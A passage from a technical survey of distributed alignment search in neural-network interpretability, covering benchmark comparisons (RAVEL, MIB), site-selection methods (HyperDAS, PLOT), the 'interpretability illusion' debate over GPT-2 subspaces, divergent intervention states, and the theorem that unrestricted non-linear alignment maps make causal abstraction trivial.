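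The comparisons showed up most clearly at layer 10, a token or two after the price. Scores then dropped for several tokens and rose again at the last one, so Alpaca seems to finish the comparisons early and copy the results to the position where it writes its answer. Each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the vector's dimensions.

The rotation matrix in Boundless DAS has 16.8 million entries, so the method could simply have fitted the training examples. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the learned alignments on new prompts without retraining. A rotation learned for the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA of the alignment for both limits fell only from 86 to 83 per cent when they put irrelevant text before the instructions, and by the same amount when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000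 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the alignment's IIA was still 71 per cent, which suggests that the model often makes the right comparisons and then gives the wrong answer.

They also ran the method on an untrained model of the same size. It scored up to 69 per cent on the training task, close to the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer, and could find a subspace that made the model output "dog" or "give". It scored zero on the new prompts. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect in small untrained networks, where DAS could raise IIA only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Tests on new kinds of prompts are therefore much better evidence than a high score on the training task, although even a subspace that passes them may act by a route the network does not normally use.

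Alpaca is now an old model. Since 2023, researchers have compared DAS with other methods on shared benchmarks and looked for ways to choose where to apply it that take less compute.

### Comparisons with neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoders

The algorithm in the price task had at most two variables to separate, but a vector for "Paris" has to carry the city's country, language, continent and much else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for separating such attributes. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each.

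Suppose we swap the continent subspace from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The benchmark's Disentangle score is the average of the two. Copying the whole vector scores poorly because it changes every attribute.

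Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version whose loss also includes the average failure on all the other attributes. They compared both with several other ways of dividing up the activation vector in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, using the best layer for each method. The scores are percentages on entities or prompt wordings not used in training.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
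|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS did best while swapping a subspace with about 4 per cent of the dimensions. It could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods also had difficulty with those pairs, so the cause is probably how Llama 2 stores these facts. The separation developed gradually across layers, with Iso for the country attribute rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

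The ranking partly reflects differences in what the methods were trained on. DAS trains on examples of the swaps that the benchmark scores. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without them, and the linear classifier used here to choose its features for each attribute wasn't trained on swaps either.

*MIB* removes part of this difference. It trains a mask on successful and failed swaps to choose among neurons, principal components or autoencoder features, so that every method at least gets the same help with selection. These are its IIA percentages for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, at the best layer:

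| Method | City's country | City's continent | Position of the correct option | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 64 | 83 | 91 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 59 | 80 | 73 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 54 | 74 | 74 | 56 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 57 | 72 | 65 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 62 | 68 | 45 |

DAS scores highest in every column, by 3 points for continents and by 17 for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Autoencoder features do no better than neurons, which is disappointing because they were meant to improve on them. But DAS is the only method in the table that builds its directions from the proposed algorithm, so *MIB* uses it as a target for methods that work without a proposed algorithm.

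The carried 1 remains hard to find. If we copy its value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the answer should drop from 42 to 32, because 0 + 7 is less than ten and nothing is carried. No method produced this change reliably, and in Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, all of them were at chance. The models may not use a carried 1 at all, or may store it in a form that no flat subspace captures. Entrants in a competition on the benchmark tried more flexible maps. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding a nonlinear step during DAS training raised the country score in Llama 3.1 from 64 to 79 but left the score for the carried 1 at 65. They warn that such maps may learn the variable themselves when the model doesn't contain it.

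### Choosing the site automatically

All the DAS results on these benchmarks depend on which token and layer the researcher chose. On RAVEL, the usual choice of token is the last one in the entity's name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to choose the tokens, though the researcher still chooses the layer. This transformer receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on both prompts. It then pairs tokens in the source with tokens in the base and produces a subspace for the attribute. It does this by outputting a vector v and reflecting a learned set of directions with the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps them at right angles to each other.

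On RAVEL with Llama 3, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7 per cent when a separate HyperDAS model was trained for each kind of entity, and 80.7 when a single model covered all five. Multi-task DAS at the fixed token scored 76.0. For one attribute, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training multi-task DAS. HyperDAS needed less memory when there were many attributes. For all 23, it used 68 gigabytes including the target model, while multi-task DAS needed about 110.

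A network this powerful can get high Cause and Iso scores without isolating anything. If its input includes the part of the base prompt that specifies the queried attribute, it can make a swap when that attribute is the target and do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the network. They also penalized it for matching one source token to many base tokens, and allowed only one-to-one matches in the final test.

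Some doubt remains about what the better score means. For cities with three-token names, HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last token of the source's name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base's name. If the model stores the country in a subspace at one token, we would expect to read and write it at the same position. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that treated base and source alike, the average fell to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of that loss came from verbs, though, and on cities the symmetric version did slightly better than the original.

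Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, avoid training anything during the search. For each variable i in the algorithm, they record how swapping it changes the answer over a set of base–source pairs, and combine these changes into a vector u_i. They do the same for each candidate site j in the network, which gives v_j. A variable and a site that play the same role should have similar vectors. The method then gives each variable a fixed amount of weight to distribute over the sites, and looks for the weights Π_ij that minimize

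Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²

plus a term that keeps the weights spread out. This is an optimal transport problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The search can start with whole layers and then repeat inside the best one, using groups of neurons or principal components. It can also stop at the layer and let DAS learn the subspace there.

Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on the equality task, on a small recurrent network that adds two 4-bit binary numbers, and on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2. The variables were the carried digits for addition, and the position and label of the correct option for the multiple-choice questions.

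| Task | Method | Average IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | PLOT on neurons | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| Equality | DAS, all layers | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT on principal components | 0.936 | 20.4 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 seconds |
| Binary addition | DAS, all steps | 0.991 | 54.7 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT on principal components | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
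| Multiple choice | Masks on principal components | 0.857 | 15 minutes |
| Multiple choice | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| Multiple choice | DAS, all layers | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

Using PLOT to choose the layer made DAS about 20 times faster on the multiple-choice questions and lowered accuracy by two points, which is no more than the variation between runs. Masks on principal components were even faster and nearly as accurate, so optimal transport isn't needed for much of the speedup.

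The equality result is surprising, because Geiger and colleagues had found that whole neurons scored at most 73 per cent on this task and that a rotation was necessary. The two studies used different networks, and the 2023 search tried only adjacent neurons and those nearest to the learned rotation, while PLOT can combine any neurons from all three layers. Unlike an ordinary swap, PLOT also multiplies the difference between source and base by an adjustable strength, which in this experiment ranged from 1 to 16 and was shared among the chosen neurons. A neuron can therefore move well past its value on the source, into states that no input produces. The high score shows that a few neurons are enough to control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the network keeps the variable in them.

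## When a learned subspace changes the output by a route the network does not use

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions along which swaps change the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts. A swap can succeed by putting the network into a state that it never reaches on its own, so success does not by itself show that the network carries the variable along those directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens and gives examples from two versions of GPT-2.

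### Disconnected and dormant directions

Swapping the value along a direction changes the output only if the base and source differ along that direction and the later layers respond to the change. Makelov and colleagues point out that a single direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part differs between the base and source but is disconnected, which means it has no effect on the output whatever its value. The other part could affect the output but is dormant, which means it stays almost constant across ordinary inputs.

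Suppose a network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs the sum of the second and third neurons. The output always equals x, and only the third neuron contributes to it, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
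| First neuron, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 |

The base's component along the last direction is 0.71, and the source's is 3.54. The swap multiplies the difference, 2.83, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base's activations. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs and the second passes it on to the output, although neither normally contributes to the output. Here the output moves only halfway to 5. In Makelov and colleagues' version of the network, the output includes twice the second neuron's value, so it reaches 5, as it would if we had swapped the third neuron.

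More generally, let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we swap along v = d cos α + m sin α, the state moves along m by

cos α × sin α × d·(h_s − h_b),

where h_s and h_b are the source and base activations. This is largest at α = 45°, where the dormant direction receives half of the difference between the inputs. Since DAS adjusts its directions to move the output, it can settle on an equal mixture like this one.

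MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space. The remaining dimensions, at right angles to the null space, make up its row space.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Wang and others had already traced how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and others found that it contributes almost nothing.

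Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions for the order of the names, one in that block's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful swap should make the model give the wrong name. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

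| What they swapped | Reduction of the gap (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its null-space part only | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, even though that part can't influence the output by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the formula predicts. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when reduced to the part that the name-copying heads read.

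The MLP result had the same problem with a larger subspace. With 100 dimensions the reduction rose to 62 per cent, but it fell to 17 per cent when the researchers swapped the null-space and row-space parts separately, so that differences in one could no longer affect the other. They also trained DAS on the neurons of a block with random weights and added the change in that block's output to the real block's output. This worked better than the original direction, so the effect doesn't require the block to have learned anything about the task.

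In a second experiment, they used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 40 pairs of facts that it recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained DAS to find a single MLP direction whose value could be swapped in from one fact's prompt to change the model's answer to the other. For example, a swap from a prompt about the Colosseum should make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often worked, but swapping only the row-space part of the direction, or the whole MLP activation, had little effect.

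ROME, a method by Meng and others for editing facts, adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to an MLP block's output matrix W. For any swap along a direction v, we can set a = (v·(h_s − h_b))Wv and choose b so that b·h_b = 1. The edit then changes the block's output on the base exactly as the swap does. An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which could explain why Hase and others found that successful edits were a poor guide to where facts are stored. Makelov and colleagues also approximated actual ROME edits by changing activations along one direction, with a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part, the approximation achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

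They expect such directions to be common in any MLP block between a part of the network that writes a variable to the residual stream and a part that reads it. The block's neurons receive the variable through the residual stream, so some disconnected direction will probably vary with it. Because the output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, some direction in the neurons can reproduce the signal that later layers read.

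### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that an ordinary distributed representation will usually have a null-space part too, because the directions along which inputs vary the activations need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. On this view, losing some of the effect when we remove the null-space part results from this geometry and doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

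Their example is the three-neuron network in which the output counts the second neuron twice. The third neuron is the obvious correct answer, but its direction splits into a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the row-space part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

That result depends on the length of the row-space part, which is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and believe that this would make the loss even larger. In fact it removes the loss:

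| Direction | Whole direction | Row-space part | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of the first two | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test once they are rescaled. The network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and the row-space parts of both directions lie along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the row space has 768 dimensions.

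Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also warn that the reduction in the gap can mislead. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the model's answer stays the same. However, the average gap in these sentences was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this reduction is large for one block at one token, because several parts of the network usually contribute to such a signal.

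In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained and tested DAS on the same single pair. The implied algorithm just returns the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would fit it. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

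The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and found an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP neurons. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' order. Both sides also accept that the labels in the three-neuron network depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation, one axis is the sum of the first two neurons and carries x, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which would make explanations less natural because these parts tend to have different functions.

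Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space part is not enough to discredit a direction, and their standards of high IIA and testing on many new examples would have excluded both disputed cases. But testing on new examples would not have been enough by itself. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on names and a sentence template that DAS had not trained on, and it still closed almost half of the gap. This result and the random-weight experiment are good evidence that a swap can influence an answer at a place where the network doesn't carry the variable. In their reply, Wu and colleagues give no reason to think that this could never happen with a high IIA.

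### States that no input produces

The network produces only hidden states of the form (x, 0, x), so the state (3, 2, 1) cannot occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the wider problem of interventions that create such states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call a state divergent if it falls outside the range that natural inputs produce.

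Swaps create such states easily. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from a point at the right edge and the second from a point at the top, the new point is 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Swaps always stay within the natural range only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural, as in the AND network after rotation. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes.

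Grant and colleagues measured divergence in language models with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the activation vectors in one set must move to turn it into another set. They compared altered states with natural ones, and natural states with each other as a baseline. Divergence exceeded the baseline for all three methods they tried: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS on the price-comparison task. They stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

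Some divergence is harmless. In (3, 2, 1), the unusual value of the first neuron doesn't matter because the output doesn't depend on it. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to the sign of a variable, swapping in a value of an unusual size but the same sign creates a new state without changing the computation. Whether this is acceptable depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out in a layer's total output may still invalidate a claim about the individual weights inside the layer.

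Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant natural inputs. They built a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive total means class A. The natural A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate nothing. A common way to turn B into A is to add the A average minus the B average, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises its total from 0 to 0.5. The circuit now outputs A, but the entire total comes from u₃, which no natural state activates.

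The side effects may show up only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, whose score is u₃ plus a context value minus 1. After the intervention, the circuit still answers A when the context value is below 0.75 but answers C above that. Without the intervention, it answers C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would conclude that the intervention had worked perfectly.

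### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they collect natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. They average the network's states on those inputs to get a target t, and penalize the distance between the target and the swapped state h*:

½‖h* − t‖² − ½cos(h*, t),

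where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On the price-comparison task, where they generated a matching prompt for each swap, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tried a version that acts only on the subspaces assigned to variables and fully replaces the usual DAS loss. They tested it on artificial activations with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Along the meaningful dimensions, the Earth Mover's Distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent with either loss. The new loss did better when they tested alignments on classes left out of training. Over 30 training runs, the distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on these new classes. The effect was small: each additional 0.01 of distance went with a drop in IIA of about a third of a percentage point.

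Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The averaged target can also be misleading. In the three-unit circuit, the two A states average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of zero, so the circuit would assign that average to class B.

### Checks for a claim about a subspace

We can show that a subspace can control an answer by getting a high IIA, compared with that of an irrelevant subspace, on inputs and wordings not used in training. To show that the network uses the subspace, we also need evidence about how the network sets and reads it.

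Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have computed at a token passes through one vector there. A variable can't bypass a swap at that token, as it can when we swap inside an MLP block. They also checked which parts of the network write to and read from the direction they learned in the residual stream. Among all the attention heads and MLP blocks, only the heads that Wang and others had identified wrote different values to it for the two name orders. To test whether the name-copying heads read from it, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

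In other places, we can swap the whole component and, separately, only the row-space part of the subspace, then compare the results with the original swap. If only the original swap works, we should suspect a dormant direction. The test is not conclusive, because opposing signals that normally cancel would produce a similar pattern. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely for their MLP block, partly because they found the same effect with random weights.

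Researchers should also report how far the swapped states are from natural ones, and look for ReLU units that become active only after a swap. Grant and colleagues suggest a way to test whether this divergence matters. We take the natural states that have the intended value, find those closest to the swapped state, fit a flat subspace through them, and isolate the part of the swapped state that lies outside it. We then add that part to many other natural states. If the outputs change, the divergence may be responsible for the swap's success. If they don't, the divergence is harmless in the contexts we tried, but we can't test every context. The adversarial ablations used in parameter decomposition raise a similar question because they also push networks into unnatural states.

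## How flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

DAS changes coordinates by rotating them, so it can find a variable only in a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require variables to lie in flat subspaces, and networks may store some in other shapes. When Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its length encoded the position, so one line held the same symbol at several positions. In language models, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle still lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. But most searches had used linear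 maps, so they could easily have missed one.

We can allow other shapes by replacing the rotation with any invertible function φ. We apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, and map the result back to activations with φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can no longer distinguish between algorithms if φ is unrestricted.

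### The theorem and its proof

Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem guarantees a choice of φ for each layer under which the algorithm passes every swap, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
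3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some state makes the network give it.
4. The network has room to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this is rare.

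The kind of abstraction that becomes trivial is called input-restricted distributed abstraction. "Distributed" means that φ may change a layer's coordinates before we divide them among the variables. "Input-restricted" means that we use only interchange interventions, although the source run may itself include swaps. DAS also tests this kind of abstraction, but it restricts φ to rotations. The theorem doesn't cover rotations, alignments with whole neurons, or interventions that insert arbitrary values.

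The two-neuron AND network shows how the proof works. An odd algorithm for the same task first computes D, whether the two inputs differ, and then answers "true" if x₁ is 1 and D is false. No rotation can make this algorithm fit the network. Copying D from (0, 0) into (1, 0) should change the answer to "true", so the score must rise, while copying D from (0, 1) into (1, 1) should change the answer to "false", so the score must fall. But the source differs from the base by the same vector in both cases, so any rotation shifts both scores by the same amount.

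An unrestricted φ avoids the problem. It can give each of the network's four hidden states a two-number code:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Code | D |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1–1 | false |
| (1, 0) | 2–2 | true |
| (0, 1) | 3–3 | true |
| (1, 1) | 4–4 | false |

We say that the first number carries D, which is true in that it identifies the whole input. If we copy D from (1, 1) into (1, 0), we get the code 4–2, which no input produces. The algorithm outputs "true" for this swap, because x₁ is 1 in the base and D is false in the source. We therefore let φ⁻¹ map 4–2 to an unused hidden state that makes the network output "true". Setting both neurons to 1 works, because their total exceeds 1.8. We choose a different state for each of the other eleven mixed codes in the same way, and all sixteen swaps succeed.

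The general proof does this one layer at a time. It gives every state that can occur a different number in every coordinate, which is possible because there are countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. After a swap, the mixed code still contains enough information to determine the algorithm's answer, and φ⁻¹ sends it to a state that produces that answer. The algorithm's steps therefore take place in φ, while the network only converts the final state into an output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, because building φ requires complete knowledge of the network and its hidden states.

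### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a φ, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps. A reversible network splits a vector into two halves and repeatedly adds to each half a learned function of the other, so subtraction can undo every step. More layers or wider layers make the map more flexible.

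They first repeated the original DAS experiments on the equality task. With a rotation as the map, IIA for the two comparisons again fell sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it stayed close to 100 per cent in every layer. The drop therefore depended on the map's flexibility, though it had looked like evidence about where the network merges its comparisons. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the first layer.

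IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that variable. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states contained the object's identity and that the reversible network was too small to use it. So a low IIA may mean only that the map was not flexible enough.

The second task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small. The algorithm's variable records which of the two names the sentence repeats. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with an eight-layer map at the middle layer, IIA was close to 100 per cent in untrained models of every size.

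These untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. They also can't pass every possible swap, because when the base and source are the same sentence, φ⁻¹ restores the original vector and the model gives its usual wrong answer. The correct answers appear only when a swap creates a new state, so they come from the map rather than from any ability of the model.

The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, so its score did not reflect this change. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. How flexible a map must be to score well may therefore be more informative than the best score any map can achieve.

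### The triviality objection in philosophy

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that a system does so if we can map its states to the states of a computational model so that their transitions match. Putnam and Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. A rock passes through a series of states as it warms in the sun, and we could label these states with the successive steps of any program.

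Chalmers replied in his 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" He required the computation's state to have several components, each realized in a separate part of the system. The causal relations between the parts must mirror those between the components. Labeling successive states of the whole rock doesn't meet this requirement.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already requires separate variables with the right causal relations. φ can get around this requirement by redefining the parts. They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task that has two intermediate gates. One gate computes whether the left pair matches, but nothing uses the result. The other computes the whole answer from all four inputs, and the output copies it.

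The circuit never compares the right pair separately. But we can define a new variable, "the right pair matches", that is true when the two gates agree. Suppose both pairs match in the base and the left pair doesn't match in the source. To copy the left comparison into the base while keeping the new variable true, we must set both gates to false. The output changes to "no", as the usual algorithm predicts. The swap works because, in the new coordinates, changing the unused gate while keeping the new variable fixed also changes the answer.

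Geiger and colleagues accept even this as implementation in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the circuit in terms of the algorithm. They deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

### Ways to limit the map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This blocks the construction in the proof, as the AND network shows. The restriction is also partly justified because a network's layers usually start with a matrix multiplication, which can read a linear variable directly. However, we may miss variables with other shapes. We may also find a variable that the network doesn't use, since a rotation can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports more cases in which linear maps join causally unrelated features into an imitation of the proposed variable. In that paper, rotations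 failed on tasks that required more flexible maps, but adding a general linear step to the rotation could make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

We can also require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the name task with names absent from the map's training data, IIA was low, which suggests that the map had learned about particular names. But the near-perfect scores on untrained models also came from sentences outside the training data, so a random selection of unseen examples is too weak a test. The new inputs must differ in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm, such as new names or, in the price task, a different currency. Geiger and colleagues favour this approach because we usually want an explanation to predict behaviour we haven't observed. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear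 maps helped predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. A map that works on one kind of new input may still fail on another.

Another option is to report IIA together with the complexity of the map. This would distinguish the trained 410-million-weight model, where a rotation is almost enough, from the untrained one, which needs several non-linear layers. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or penalize a probe's complexity, but never agreed on one.

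An easier check is to compare the result with a random network. If the same map does equally well on random weights, its score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Nor is it evidence against the algorithm, because a powerful map would succeed whether or not the trained network uses the variable. A much higher score on the trained network is more encouraging, but training could also have made the relevant information easier to extract without making the network use it as the algorithm does.

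### How many algorithms fit one small network

Even without a flexible map, several explanations may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler steps compute XOR. For example, we could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or we could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

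The researchers took two candidate algorithms and tried to match each intermediate step to a group of whole neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm, after excluding those that only narrowed the range of activations in another match. They also worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then identifying which logical steps each neuron could perform. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

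The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four functions.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may compute a variable in one layer and pass it on to the next, in which case both locations are right. The perfect fit of two different algorithms is harder to explain away. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and the researchers doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron. They also note that we may not need a unique explanation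 only to predict or control the network. Their networks are tiny, so we don't know how common the problem is in language models, where nobody can list all the alternatives.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

Some of the freedom in choosing an alignment makes no difference. For example, if a variable occupies a block of ten coordinates, two training runs might find the same block but describe it with different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify exactly which changes of this kind are always safe.

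They start with a correct abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block, and consider only interventions on whole blocks. They then apply an invertible transformation T to all the coordinates. Their theorem states that T preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if and only if

T = σ ∘ D,

where D transforms each block separately and σ rearranges the coordinates. We must also update the record of which coordinates belong to which variable. D can be non-linear, so curvature inside a block does no harm. The danger comes from mixing blocks.

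Their example has two blocks of one binary coordinate each, x₁ and x₂. If we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and keep y₂ = x₂, we lose no information. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, and recovering x₁ requires both new coordinates, so x₁ no longer has a block of its own. Some transformations that mix blocks still preserve a particular abstraction, but any transformation outside the safe class breaks at least one abstraction.

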